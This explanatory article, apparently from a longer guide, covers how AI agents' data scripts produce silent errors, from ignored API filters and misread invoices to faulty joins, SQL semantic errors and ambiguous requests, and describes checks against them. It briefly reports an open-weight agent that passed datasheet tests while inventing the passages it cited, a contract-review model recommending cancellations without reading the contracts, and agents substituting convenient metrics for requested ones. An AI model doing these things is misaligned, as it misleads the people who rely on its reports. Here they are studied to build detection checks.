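*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, a paper by researchers at Virginia Tech and the drug company Genentech, reports similar behaviour without an intermediary. The researchers sent requests with plausible but wrong filter names to 15 public research services. Ten ignored at least one such filter and returned the unfiltered count with a success status. ChEMBL, a database of chemical compounds, returned 2,921,148 instead of 4,225, about 691 times the correct count. The other five rejected the unknown names.

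Three services also ignored a valid filter if its value contained a typo, and 6 of the 14 that the team could test sent fewer records per page than requested and reported no error. Altogether, 11 of the 15 had at least one of these faults. These services are well known and well documented, so there is little reason to expect a small company's sales software to do better.

The same team tested agents on nine of these services, using documentation with one wrong filter name. Seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, reported a wrong count in 89.8 percent of runs. Three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which are stronger models, detected more of these faults but still reported a wrong count in 57.8 percent of runs. With correct documentation, the GPT-5.6 models were right every time.

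Rejecting any parameter name not on the service's published list reduced the open-weight models' wrong answers to 21.0 percent, but this check cannot catch a bad value under a valid name. On iNaturalist, a service that records wildlife sightings, the team documented a date filter with the day first, a format that the service silently ignores. There, 97.1 percent of the answers were wrong without the check, and all were wrong with it. A date in the wrong format could affect the shop's weekly sales request in the same way.

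Errors can also arise in the wrapper, the code that translates between an agent and an API. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) reports 91 confirmed silent failures in 15 scientific tools, with 52 traced to the API and 25 to the wrapper. In one case, a genetics database supplied a field showing which submissions counted towards its overall classification, but the wrapper omitted that field. The researchers chose tools with suspected problems, so their counts don't indicate how common such failures are.

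### Checking whether a filter worked

The script can check the records it receives against its request. If it asked for sales from November 30 to December 6, every row should have a date in that week. The script can remove any rows that don't, as HL7 recommends when a server has ignored a filter. This corrects the result as long as the service returned all of its records and not just the first page. It can't recover sales that are missing because the service wrongly returned an empty result.

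Some services return only a total, so the script has no dates to check. It can instead request a different week and compare the totals. If they match, the service may be ignoring the filter. In the tests of public research services, this comparison exposed 26 of 28 ignored filter names. A small shop may get false alarms, since it can easily have 41 sales in two different weeks. Requesting a third week would usually show whether the filter works.

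When a filtered request returns nothing, *SilentProbe* recommends repeating it without the filter. If the unfiltered request returns thousands of sales, the connection works, but this doesn't show whether the filter failed or the shop sold nothing that week. A better test is to keep the filter, with the dates written in the same way, and request a week in which the shop certainly had sales. If that result is also empty, the request is wrong, and the script should report an error instead of zero sales.

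## Documents and files read wrongly

Some of the product costs used to calculate the shop's margin come from 60 PDF invoices. The script extracts the text of each invoice, works out its layout, picks out the fields and converts them into numbers and dates. An error at any step can leave a plausible but wrong amount in the table.

### From the page to the field

A PDF invoice exported from accounting software usually contains text, while a scanned one may contain only an image. Ordinary text extraction returns an empty result for such a scan without raising an exception, so a script that adds up the amounts it finds counts the invoice as zero. Reading a scan requires optical character recognition (software that identifies characters in an image) or an AI model that accepts images, and both can misread a digit. In an example from *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026), a test of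 document-reading systems, an extra digit made a software timeout ten times as long.

Many PDFs don't record which table column each piece of text belongs to, so software infers the columns from the text's position. For example, an invoice might have columns for code, quantity, discount, unit price and amount. One row lists six units at 12.50 for a total of 75.00, with the discount left blank. A tool that splits rows at the gaps finds only four values and puts the last two one column too far left. The script then records 12.50 as the discount and 75.00 as the unit price, which is six times too high. A tool can also assign a value to a neighboring label. In *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?*, one system gave a skill a score of 90 instead of 92 because the next skill on the page had a 90.

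The script then has to find the right line. If an invoice shows a subtotal of $500, a discount of $50 and a total of $450, code that searches for the first "total" takes the $500, because "subtotal" contains "total".

Sometimes the correct value depends on a rule elsewhere in the document. *ExtractBench Pro* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an investment report followed by several amendments. The original table on page 5 values one holding at 181,170, but a restatement on page 32 values it at 164,865, and according to a note on page 2, a "restatement" replaces all earlier tables. A system that overlooks the restatement gets 308 of the document's 3,986 fields wrong, even though every wrong value appears in the document. The same error can occur when a supplier sends a corrected invoice after the original.

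### Converting text to numbers and dates

Many European suppliers write twelve and a half as "12,50". Python's standard number conversion raises an exception on this text. An agent may respond by making the script remove all commas, which works for "1,250" on an American invoice but turns "12,50" into 1250. Even without that change, the script converts a German supplier's "1.250", meaning one thousand two hundred and fifty, to 1.25 and raises no exception.

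Checking that quantity times price equals the total doesn't always catch dropped decimal commas. Three units at 12,50 cost 37,50. If the software drops both commas, it reads a price of 1250 and a total of 3750, and the check still passes.

Scripts can also swap the day and month in a date. A British supplier writes December 3, 2026 as 03/12/2026, which a script set to American dates reads as March 12. On 132 days of the year, the swap gives a different valid date. If the day is above 12, as in 25/12/2026, a strict script raises an exception. Some date-reading software instead switches to day-first order for that entry alone, so a single column can contain both readings.

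If the shop's script takes each product's cost from the latest invoice, swapping the day and month on one invoice can make it use an old price. Suppose the supplier raised a price on an invoice dated December 3. The script reads the date as March 12, so it treats an October invoice as the latest and uses the October price.

### Automatic conversion in spreadsheets

Spreadsheet programs automatically convert text that resembles a date or a number. The best-documented damage is in genetics, where Excel turned the gene symbol SEPT2 into September 2 and MARCH1 into March 1. Researchers first described the problem in 2004. *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature* (Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta, 2016) checked Excel files attached to papers in 18 journals. Of 3,597 papers with gene lists, 704 (19.6 percent) contained converted names. In 166 of the 987 affected files, nothing else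 in the file could identify the original gene.

*Gene name errors* (Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues, 2021) searched a wider range of journals and found errors in 30.9 percent of papers from 2014 to 2020 (3,436 of 11,117). The yearly share stayed between 28 and 33 percent, so this doesn't mean the problem had grown. The later study also counted a kind of error that the first had missed. Spreadsheets store a date as a count of days since the start of 1900, so if someone reformats a column as numbers, September 2, 2016 becomes 42615. Such five-digit numbers accounted for about 16 percent of the affected files that the team examined more closely.

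Excel's language setting can also affect which gene names it turns into dates. The gene AGO2 became August 2 in a few files, possibly because Excel was set to a language such as Italian or Spanish, in which August is *agosto*.

Since then, the committee that names human genes has renamed the most vulnerable ones, such as SEPT1, which is now SEPTIN1. *Gene Updater* (2022) still found date errors in 28 of 81 gene files published in June 2022. In October 2023, Microsoft let users of Excel for Windows and Mac switch off automatic conversions, according to MyBroadband's *Microsoft adds Excel setting to fix scientific data mess-up* (2023). Conversion remains the default. The setting also has no effect while a macro (a small program inside Excel) is running, according to Windows Central's *Scientists and data enthusiasts rejoice*, so it doesn't protect automations that rely on macros.

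Abeysooriya and colleagues recommend scripts in languages such as Python, which don't turn gene names into dates. But pandas, a Python library that agents often use for tables, also infers data types. If a column contains only digits, pandas normally reads the product code "00417" as the number 417.

The owner can also cause a conversion by opening the data in Excel to check it. Microsoft lists opening a CSV file, a table stored as plain text, among the actions that trigger conversion. If the owner opens the script's price list and saves it, Excel may change the product code "MAR10" to a date before the script's next run.

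### Rows lost between files

For eight days in the fall of 2020, an automated transfer of laboratory results left 15,841 positive COVID-19 tests in England out of the public figures and the contact-tracing system. Hancock, then health secretary, explained the failure to Parliament in *Coronavirus update on testing and treatments* and said patients had received their results as usual. Public Health England, the agency responsible, had initially reported 50,786 cases for that period, about 76 percent of the total.

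According to BBC News' *Excel*, laboratories sent their results as text files, and the agency's software copied them into templates in XLS, an Excel format from 1987. An XLS sheet holds about 65,000 rows. Each test took up several rows, so a template held only about 1,400 cases, and the software left out the rest. Those figures imply about 46 rows per case, more than "several" suggests.

Officials denied that the old format was to blame and said the system had not uploaded some files because they exceeded a size limit. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, noted in 2021 that the full story was still not public. Under either explanation, comparing the number of cases the laboratories sent with the number that arrived would have revealed the loss.

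The error dropped many more cases from some areas' data than from others', largely by chance. Fetzer and Graeber, in *Non-Technical Summary*, compared otherwise similar areas and estimated that the delay in contact tracing led to more than 125,000 additional infections and more than 1,500 deaths. These figures come from that statistical comparison, not from tracing individual cases to the error.

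### Documents cut to fit a model

AI models accept a limited amount of text at a time. A script can stay under the limit by sending only the start of each document, and the model then answers from that part.

In June 2025, ProPublica reported on a script that had reviewed contracts of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). Software engineer Sahil Lavingia wrote it for the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body. The script used an AI model in two passes, first to extract details such as each contract's total value, and then to classify whether the VA could cancel the contract. It flagged more than 2,000 contracts.

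In both passes, the model received only the first 10,000 characters of each contract. That is roughly 1,700 words of ordinary English, though ProPublica puts it at about 2,500. Newer OpenAI models could have taken more than 50 times as much text. Lavingia said the VA's existing contract required using an older model.

The model reached decisions despite the missing text. For one contract it marked every field "not found" but still recommended cancellation, on the assumption that the services were administrative. The contract was for maintaining the ceiling lifts that hospital staff use to move patients. The model also had instructions to flag contracts related to diversity programs but found very few. Procurement experts told ProPublica that such information was unlikely to appear in the first few pages.

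The model put the value of about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. Truncation doesn't explain all the wrong values, since some came from outdated versions of contracts and others were unrelated numbers on the same page. A list of the most common values would have exposed the problem by showing $34 million about 1,100 times, for a total of about $37.4 billion.

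ProPublica found that the VA had canceled at least two dozen of the flagged contracts, but this doesn't show that the script's errors caused the cancellations. Lavingia said that people reviewed every contract before cancellation and that VA staff corrected the wrong values. The VA also described several rounds of review, but no one reviews the shop's weekly report in this way.

Output limits can also cause data loss. If a model shortens a list of invoice lines to fit its limit, the file is valid but has rows missing. When the model instead reaches the limit halfway through the list, the output is often malformed and the script crashes.

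### How accurately current systems read documents

Text similarity, a common way to score document reading, barely changes when an amount is misread. On a page of 2,000 characters, one wrong digit lowers a simple similarity score from 100 to 99.95 percent.

*ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead weighs each error by how much it could mislead a reader. The target is to deduct at least 10 of 100 points for a changed amount, however long the page is, and nothing for a harmless change, such as writing 1,250 as 1250. For most types of content, the score is the lower of two numbers. One measures how much content the system recovered, and the other starts at 100 and falls with each detected error according to its severity.

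One system added a table of percentages that wasn't in the document. Its output scored 98.6 points on a measure from *ParseBench* (2026), the test's predecessor, the same as the output of a system that had invented nothing. On the new measure, the output with the invented table scored 58.7 and the other scored 100.

Across 4,317 pages, LlamaParse scored highest, with 90.1 overall. Claude Opus 5.5 was the best general-purpose model at 85.7, and the best open-weight model reached 77.1. The penalties reflect the researchers' judgment of what matters, so a score of 90 doesn't mean that 90 percent of the values are right. The researchers work for LlamaIndex, which sells LlamaParse.

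*ExtractBench Pro*, from the same company, is closer to the shop's task because systems must return specified fields. It uses 100 artificial documents with 144,141 values in total. The accuracy score for each document is 2C / (M + G), where C is the number of correct values, M the number the system returned and G the number it should have returned. Both missing and invented values lower the score. The table shows selected results from November 2026.

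| System | Average accuracy score | Documents without any error | Cost per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% | 59 of 100 | 95.2¢ |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93.1% | 61 of 100 | 41.2¢ |
| LlamaExtract, highest setting | 92.7% | 56 of 100 | 36.6¢ |
| Datalab | 82.5% | 42 of 100 | 7.3¢ |

For each of 84 documents, at least one of the three best systems got everything right. That would help an owner only if they could tell which of the three outputs to trust.

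The researchers made these documents difficult on purpose and adjusted them until most systems failed, so systems should do much better on ordinary invoices. Many score above 95 percent on older tests. Even so, if a system reads 99 percent of values correctly, each invoice has ten values and the errors are independent, about six of the shop's 60 invoices will contain at least one error.

Earlier models sometimes failed more visibly. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and Kiela, February 2026) tested whether models could fill in a financial form with 369 fields, and none returned a valid file. A script would normally crash on an invalid file, but it would accept a complete one with a few wrong amounts.

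### Correct values from a faulty process

An agent can also give the correct value from a document without having read it. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (Ye and Lin, 2026) reports a case at the chipmaker Infineon, where agents extract values from datasheets, which list the technical properties of electronic components. The main test covered 25 values for three components, and an answer passed if it matched the datasheet. During development, the open-weight model Qwen passed without opening any datasheets and made up the passages it cited. A setting meant to guarantee well-formed answers had blocked it from using its tools.

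Qwen may have known the values from its training data, since manufacturers publish these datasheets. Its answers were right, but in that case they would have been the same even if the manufacturer had changed a value the day before. The shop's agent could similarly repeat last month's price from its notes instead of opening the new invoice.

To catch such cases, Ye and Lin recorded every tool call and wrote two rules. The first flags runs in which the agent never opened or navigated the datasheet. The second flags runs in which the agent opened or navigated the datasheet but never searched its text or extracted a table, as it would to double-check a value. Neither rule checks the value itself.

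The rules caught all 50 planted faults, but how the researchers planted them guaranteed this. They removed the navigation tools in 25 runs and the search and table tools in the other 25, then set the answer to a correct value. Each run therefore lacked exactly the tool calls that one of the rules checks for. The result confirms that the rules work as written, but not that they catch other faults.

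The rules also raised no false alarms in 207 normal runs with correct answers. But those runs repeatedly covered the same 25 values, so the researchers could rule out only a false-alarm rate above about 11 percent per value.

In a further test of 100 runs, the tools returned either nothing or text from the wrong datasheet. The agents, running on Claude and GPT-5.1, gave no answer in 92 runs and a wrong answer in the other eight. In six of those eight, they had accurately reported what the wrong datasheet contained. One agent reported a motor driver's operating temperature as that of a light sensor. Neither rule could flag these agents, because they had used their tools.

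A better check was to search the intended datasheet for the passage the agent quoted. Of the runs with the wrong datasheet, 11 included a quotation, and none of those quotations appeared in the intended datasheet. The shop's script could likewise save the line it took each amount from and search for that line in the invoice. This would catch an invented amount or one from another invoice, but not a subtotal mistaken for the total, because the subtotal is also in the invoice.

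## Wrong joins, filters and totals

By this stage the shop's script has a table of costs and a table of sales. Even if every value in both is correct, the margin can be wrong, because the script may pair the wrong rows or calculate something other than what the owner wanted.

### How joins drop and repeat rows

Suppose each sale is for one unit, and the two tables look like this:

| Product sold | Revenue |
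|---|---|
| A | $30 |
| A | $30 |
| B | $40 |
| C | $10 |

| Product in the cost table | Unit cost |
|---|---|
| A | $20 |
| B | $25 |
| D | $8 |

An inner join keeps only rows whose key appears in both tables. Here it returns three rows, two for A and one for B, and drops the sale of C. A left join keeps every row of the first table, so it returns four rows and leaves the cost of C empty.

If C cost $9, the true margin is 33 percent, and neither join gives that figure. The inner join gives 35 percent because it leaves out C's low-margin sale. The left join gives 41 percent because the script counts C's revenue but has no cost to subtract.

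An inner join pairs each row of the first table with every row of the second that has the same key. If key k appears in aₖ rows of the first table and bₖ rows of the second, the number of rows in the result is

rows = Σ (aₖ × bₖ),

added up over all keys. In the example, that is 2 × 1 for A, 1 × 1 for B, 1 × 0 for C and 0 × 1 for D, or three rows.

This formula explains both silent errors. The script needs exactly one cost for each product sold, so that every bₖ is 1 and the result has as many rows as the sales table. If the supplier sent a corrected invoice and the cost table contains both versions for A, A contributes 2 × 2 = 4 rows, and each sale of A counts twice. If bₖ is 0, the product's sales disappear. Without any key, every row in one table matches every row in the other, as in the 25-row table from Yan and colleagues.

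Empty keys can also multiply rows. In pandas, two empty keys count as equal, so joining 20 sales without a product code to three costs without one produces 60 rows. Databases normally don't match empty keys, so the same join there would drop those 20 sales.

Agents also choose the wrong kind of join. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026), a review of agents' errors in building data pipelines, describes inner joins that excluded valid rows and full outer joins that added spurious ones, because a full outer join keeps unmatched rows from both tables. *NL2SQL-BUGs* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request for all students and their grades, including students who haven't taken a course. An inner join returns a list that looks complete but leaves those students out.

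### Errors that cancel out

Suppose the owner also wants sales by customer, and the script uses an inner join to add names from a customer list. Sales total $10,000. Customers who spent $1,500 of that appear twice in the list, perhaps because they have two addresses. The join counts their sales twice, so the total becomes $8,500 + 2 × $1,500 = $11,500. An owner who knows roughly what the shop took in might notice the error.

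Now suppose that other customers, who also spent $1,500, are missing from the list.

| Customers | Actual sales | Times in the list | Sales after the join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed once | $7,000 | 1 | $7,000 |
| Listed twice | $1,500 | 2 | $3,000 |
| Not listed | $1,500 | 0 | $0 |
| Total | $10,000 | | $10,000 |

The total is right again, but the report counts some customers' sales twice and omits other customers' sales. In general, a customer who spent Vₖ and appears bₖ times in the list changes the total by (bₖ − 1) × Vₖ. These changes can be positive or negative, so they can add up to zero. The number of rows also stays the same if the double-counted and omitted customers made the same number of purchases.

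An exact match would be a coincidence, but partial cancellation is enough to hide the problem. If the missing customers had spent $1,300 instead, the total would be $10,200. An owner might ignore a 2 percent difference, even though the breakdown would be wrong by $2,800.

Repeated rows can go unnoticed in a profit margin even when no rows are missing, because they raise both revenue and cost. Suppose the $10,000 of sales cost the shop $7,000, for a margin of 30 percent, and the repeated rows add $1,500 to revenue and $750 to cost. Revenue becomes $11,500 and cost $7,750, so the margin is 32.6 percent, which looks normal.

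### Checks around a join

The simplest check is that no customer appears twice in the list. In pandas, adding `validate="many_to_one"` to the join makes the script raise an exception if one does. *Unfolding Data Quality Dimensions in Practice* (2025), a survey of data-quality tools, describes ready-made checks for duplicate values and rows.

Rows that share a key may be different records, so deleting apparent duplicates isn't always the right response. *Schemas That Hold* (2026) describes an agent system that loads scientific tables into databases and sets aside rows it can't load safely. In one dataset, it set aside 32,453 rows that had different values but shared a key, because the key lacked a column needed to tell different molecules apart. A shop that sells one product in three sizes would have the same problem if the product code didn't include the size.

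The script can also count rows before and after the join. With a left join to a customer list without duplicates, the counts should be equal. If the script removes rows deliberately, it can keep them in a separate table, so that the kept and removed rows add up to the original count. *Schemas That Hold* reports that its counts matched in this way in every run, on five datasets with 45.4 million values in total.

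Loose limits on row counts catch only large errors. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (Khurana, 2026) describes a monitor that warns if a step reduces the number of rows by at least 30 percent or increases it by at least 500 percent. The limit on losses allows for steps that legitimately shrink a table, such as adding up sales by month. If the shop's repeated customers account for 15 percent of its sales rows, the join adds 15 percent and triggers no warning. The same system can require a step to return exactly as many rows as it received, which would catch this error unless the join also dropped an equal number of rows because of missing customers.

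The script can catch errors that cancel out by comparing each customer's total before and after the join. It has to group the sales by a column that was in the sales table before the join, such as the customer number. If the region comes from the customer list, the script can't check totals by region this way, because there are no regional totals from before the join.

| Check | Errors it misses |
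|---|---|
| No customer number appears twice in the list | Customers missing from the list, or one customer with two numbers |
| The number of rows stays the same | Repeated and dropped rows that cancel out, or sales left without a match by a left join |
| The overall total stays the same | Repeated and dropped amounts that cancel out |
| The total for each customer number stays the same | Numbers linked to the wrong name, or sales missing before the join |

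None of the four checks would detect sales that were already missing before the join. In a case from *DAComp* (2025), a test of data agents, an agent left out two required sources when planning its work and analysed 9,073 records instead of 11,838. Row counts before and after a later join would have matched, because the missing records never reached it.

### Errors in matching, filtering and calculating

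A single line of code can cause the errors below without raising an exception. The examples use Python and SQL, the standard language for database queries.

**Keys stored as text and as numbers.** The line `costs.get("00417", 0)` looks up a product's cost and returns 0 if the code isn't there. If the script has read that code in the cost table as the number 417, the product appears to cost nothing. pandas raises an error when a script tries to join a column of text to a column of numbers. An agent may clear the error by converting the numbers to text. The join then runs, but "417" still doesn't match "00417".

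**Dates compared as text.** In an example from Liu and colleagues, a query uses `start_date > '01/01/23'` to find courses that started after January 1, 2023, but the database writes dates as 2023-01-01. If the database stores those dates as text, it compares them character by character. Any date that begins with 2 comes after one that begins with 0, so the filter also returns courses from 2005.

**Missing values left out of an average.** `AVG(discount)` ignores empty cells. If two of four orders have discounts of $10 and $20 and the other two have empty cells, the result is $15. If an empty cell means no discount, the correct average is $7.50. Replacing empty cells with zero gives that result, but it is wrong if an empty cell means that nobody recorded the discount. *ESQ-Bench* (2026) points out that testing a query on one database may not expose the difference, because queries that treat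 missing values differently can still return the same result there.

**Filtering after grouping can produce wrong totals.** Suppose the owner wants each customer's total from orders over $100. `WHERE amount > 100` correctly filters the individual orders, but `HAVING SUM(amount) > 100` filters the customers' totals. If one customer placed three $40 orders and another placed a $150 order and a $30 order, the `HAVING` query reports $120 and $180. The correct result is $150 for the second customer and nothing for the first. A related mistake is to filter on a column from the second table after a left join. That column is empty in unmatched rows, so the filter removes the rows that the left join was meant to keep.

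**A sum instead of a rate.** A query that uses `SUM(returned)` to find the product customers return most often favours products that sell well. It ranks a product with 20 returns from 1,000 sales (2 percent) above one with 10 returns from 50 (20 percent). Averaging rates is also risky. If the shop earns 10 percent on $9,000 of sales and 50 percent on another $1,000, `AVG(margin)` gives 30 percent, but the overall margin is 14 percent. A study of older models, *Understanding, Detecting, and Repairing Real-World In-Context-Learning-Based Text-to-SQL Errors* (2025), found that generated queries often used the wrong numerator or denominator.

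Recording each measure's unit can prevent some of these calculations. *A Text-to-SQL Benchmark for Official Statistics* (Lageweg, Goes and colleagues, 2026) stores a unit with most measures and treats a query as invalid if it adds percentages from two measures or adds a weight to an amount of money. But returns and sales are both counts, so checking units wouldn't catch a ranking that uses the wrong one.

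**A calendar quarter instead of a fiscal one.** `sales["date"].dt.quarter == 1` selects January to March. If the shop's fiscal year begins in February, its first quarter runs from February to April. The two periods share two months, so the wrong total looks plausible.

The checks around a join can't detect these last errors, because both sides of the comparison contain the same mistake. If the script printed the first and last dates it used, an owner who read them would at least see that the quarter was wrong.

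### Which errors generated queries contain

Researchers have studied these mistakes mostly in text-to-SQL, where a model writes a query from a question and a description of a database. They usually use the term "semantic error" for a query that runs but doesn't answer the question.

Lageweg and colleagues tested recent models on tables from the Dutch statistics office. The table shows the problems in the queries the models wrote for the English questions when they already had the right tables. One query can have several problems.

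| Problem | Claude 5 Sonnet | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| The query doesn't run | 2.6% | 1.0% |
| Wrong calculation, such as a sum instead of an average | 8.6% | 4.6% |
| A required measure is missing | 10.6% | 8.4% |
| A required category, such as a region or year, is missing | 19.0% | 17.7% |
| The query uses an extra category | 20.6% | 14.2% |

Queries rarely failed to run, and the main problem was selecting the wrong data. When a query missed a category, the model had usually filtered on a wrong one instead of leaving the filter out. All four tested models chose wrong categories on 45 of 307 English questions, so an owner could still get a wrong answer even if several models agreed.

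When models also had to find the tables among more than 1,000, their average score for selecting the right data in join questions fell from 0.82 to 0.41, on a scale from 0 to 1. Only 27 percent of the join queries that ran used the correct tables. A shop with three spreadsheets doesn't have this problem, but it may if it also keeps copies of old price lists.

The benchmark's strictest scores understate how well the models did. No model got more than 16 percent of the questions right when its results had to match the reference answer exactly. But in 17 to 53 percent of cases per run, the query selected the right data and returned the right numbers, and the result typically differed from the reference only in its columns. For example, when asked how much electricity one sector in the town of Amstelveen used, GPT-6 Sol returned only the amount, while the reference answer also had columns for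 the region, period and sector.

Other studies disagree about which errors are most common:

| Source | What it counted | Filters | Calculations and grouping | Tables and joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *EntSQL* | Main error in 982 failed queries | 54.6% | 10.0% | Part of "other" (21.1%) |
| *Schema-Aware Localisation* | 174 queries that ran but were wrong | 15–20% | 60–70% | 15–20% |
| *Why, Where, How* | 1,160 errors in 549 queries | 14.3% | 7.6% | 21.3% |

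The difference comes partly from the questions. *EntSQL* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses business questions that depend on a company's own rules, such as when its fiscal year begins, and these rules often determine the filters. Another 14.4 percent of its failures had the wrong scope, such as the wrong reporting period or department. All its failures came from one model, Qwen 3.6 Max. *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* (2026) tested a system for Oracle databases, and its figures are estimates from inspecting the output. They cover only silent errors, while the "other" group in *EntSQL* includes queries that didn't run.

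*Why, Where, How* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) counts every error in a query, not just the main one. Wrong, missing or unnecessary columns were the largest group, at 29.3 percent. Wrong values, such as a misspelled name in a filter, made up another 11.4 percent. Four out of five queries had more than one error, so fixing the first mistake an owner finds is often not enough.

Giving a model the missing rules doesn't solve the problem either. On a sample of 212 questions from *EntSQL*, human experts with short notes on the relevant rules got 84.0 percent right. Claude Code, an agent that could run and revise its queries, got 20.3 percent right with the same notes.

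### Why repairs leave silent errors behind

Systems that run and revise their own queries remove most of the visible failures. *Reward Blindness* (2026) compares four systems, all using the 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,534 questions from BIRD, a widely used test. A simple prompt produced 684 wrong queries, 589 of them with semantic errors. The most accurate system produced 497, of which 490 had semantic errors. Semantic errors fell by only 17 percent, while other errors fell by 93 percent, from 95 to 7.

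*Querying an astronomical database using large language models* (2026) reports the same limit. When a model corrected its own queries, it fixed nearly all the errors that stopped them from running, apart from timeouts, but not the semantic errors. A query with a semantic error can return a plausible table, with no error message to show the model what to fix.

The 2025 study of older models gives a much lower figure for semantic errors, 36.1 percent of all errors on BIRD. It defines them more narrowly, as errors caused by misreading the question or the database's structure, so this figure doesn't contradict the others.

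All these shares depend on reference answers that are sometimes wrong. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o to search for mistakes in BIRD's reference queries and confirmed 106 by hand, or 6.9 percent of the questions. According to *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026), such mistakes can distort systems' scores and rankings.

### Reviewing a query for errors

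An owner who can't read SQL could ask a second model to review the query. Liu and colleagues gave six models from 2024 and early 2025 a mix of 1,019 correct and 999 wrong queries. On average, the models classified 75 percent of the queries correctly. When asked to name the type of error, none of the models identified any case of a wrong join type.

Newer models find more errors but also raise false alarms. *I-Rex* (2026), a paper about a SQL debugging tool, reports a small test of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro on two faulty queries. When the models were told that a query was wrong, they found every error in almost all conversations. When they weren't told, they still found most of the errors, but they also reported irrelevant ones in almost every conversation, so an owner couldn't tell which reported errors mattered.

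Fixed rules caused fewer false alarms in *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (Lee, 2026), which tested a small model on artificial business data. After each query, the system checked whether the query had applied the required filters and period, and whether the result was empty or contained impossible values. The checks rejected none of 140 correct queries, but 14 of the 86 answers that passed in one round of tests were wrong, as were 8 of the 24 that passed in another.

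### Formulas that differ from their neighbours

People were computing totals over the wrong rows long before AI agents existed. In 2010, the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published an analysis of government debt and growth that politicians used to support austerity. It relied on a spreadsheet in which one average left out several countries because its range was too short. In 2013, critics reported several problems with the analysis, including this range error. *ExceLint* (Barowy, Berger and Zorn, 2018) cites the case as a reason to search spreadsheets for such errors automatically.

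The spreadsheet tool ExceLint looks for formulas that break the pattern of the cells around them. It first records where each formula's inputs are relative to the formula. For example, a formula in C10 that sums C5 through C9 uses the cells one to five rows above it, so its offsets add up to −15. A formula in D10 that sums D5 through D9 has the same offset total. ExceLint uses this total as a fingerprint and divides the sheet into rectangles of cells with identical fingerprints. If changing a formula to match its neighbours would make this layout simpler, the tool flags the formula and suggests the change.

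One of the paper's examples is a timesheet with four weekly columns, B to E, and a column F for total hours. The formula in F6 adds all four weeks, so its column offsets are −4, −3, −2 and −1, which sum to −10. The five formulas below it leave out week 4, so their offsets sum to −9. ExceLint flags F6 because it is the exception. But if "total hours" means all four weeks, F6 is the only correct formula, and accepting the suggested change would make every row wrong. A person therefore has to decide which version is right.

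On 70 spreadsheets, ExceLint took a median of five seconds per spreadsheet. In the median spreadsheet, everything it flagged was a real error and it missed none, though it may have done worse on others. The method is less useful for an agent's script, which usually applies one line of code to every row. If that line leaves out week 4, it does so for every employee, so no formula differs from its neighbours.

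## Requests the agent interprets wrongly

A script can read every page, match every row and add up every column correctly, and still calculate something the owner didn't ask for. Suppose that on December 5 the owner types, "How much did the average customer spend last month?" In November, 400 people placed 500 orders worth $30,000. Twenty of those customers later returned everything they had bought, worth $3,000 in all. The shop's customer list has 1,000 names, including people who bought nothing that month.

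| What the script calculates | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average order | $30,000 / 500 | $60 |
| Average per person who ordered | $30,000 / 400 | $75 |
| The same after refunds, without the 20 who returned everything | $27,000 / 380 | $71 |
| Average per person on the customer list | $30,000 / 1,000 | $30 |

An agent can misinterpret a request and still write flawless code. For example, in a request made on December 4, "last month" could mean November or the 30 days up to December 4. An order placed on November 30 but paid for on December 1 could belong to November or December, depending on which date counts.

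*Charts as Epistemic Actions for Experience-Driven Agentic Data Analysis* (2026) includes a rule that an agent should write a "metric contract" before calculating an ambiguous measure. The contract specifies what the agent is counting, which records it excludes, which numerator, denominator, period and date it uses, and how it combines groups. Under the rule, the agent should also avoid replacing the requested measure with a convenient one, as agents did when they searched for "used" cars instead of certified pre-owned ones.

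Some requests have no sensible default. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of counting "quick pit stops" in a racing database when nobody has said how short a quick stop is. *GROUND* (2026), a test for business-data agents, includes a request for "customer lifetime value" by dealer. The company in the test has never defined that measure, so the correct response is to reject the request.

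### How Ambig-DS made clear tasks ambiguous

*Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Martell and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents notice such gaps, using prediction tasks in the style of Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions. An agent receives a table with known outcomes, builds a statistical model from it and submits predictions for new rows, which a program then scores. The researchers paired each clear task with an ambiguous version. In 51 pairs, the ambiguous version hid which column to predict (the target). In the other 61, it hid how the program would score the predictions.

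In one of the clear tasks, the agent has to predict the number of bicycles rented each hour, a column named "count". In the ambiguous version, that column is named "val_1", an invented column named "val_2" appears beside it, and the instructions are only to predict a "value". The remaining columns have neutral names such as "f_01".

To make the invented column believable, the researchers gave it the true column's values in a different order, which they derived from columns that had little to do with the true one. They then added noise until a standard model could predict both columns about equally well, although a clear difference remained in seven of the 51 tasks. Six methods of identifying the true column, some using strong AI models, were right 49 to 63 percent of the time, which was not reliably better than a coin toss.

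The clear and ambiguous versions of each scoring task differ only in their instructions. One task is to decide whether aerial photos show a cactus. The clear version specifies a scoring rule that rewards ranking the photos by how likely they are to show one, so an agent should submit probabilities. The ambiguous version mentions only "a standard evaluation procedure", so the agent can't tell whether to submit probabilities or yes-or-no answers.

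### What the five agents did

The agents chose the wrong target in 39 to 63 percent of the ambiguous tasks. The table also shows their average scores, from 0 to 1, for the clear version, the ambiguous version and the ambiguous version with one question allowed.

| Model | Wrong target, no question | Wrong target, one question | Score, clear | Score, ambiguous | Score, one question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
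| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 4% | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43% | 2% | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 47% | 18% | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59% | 4% | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
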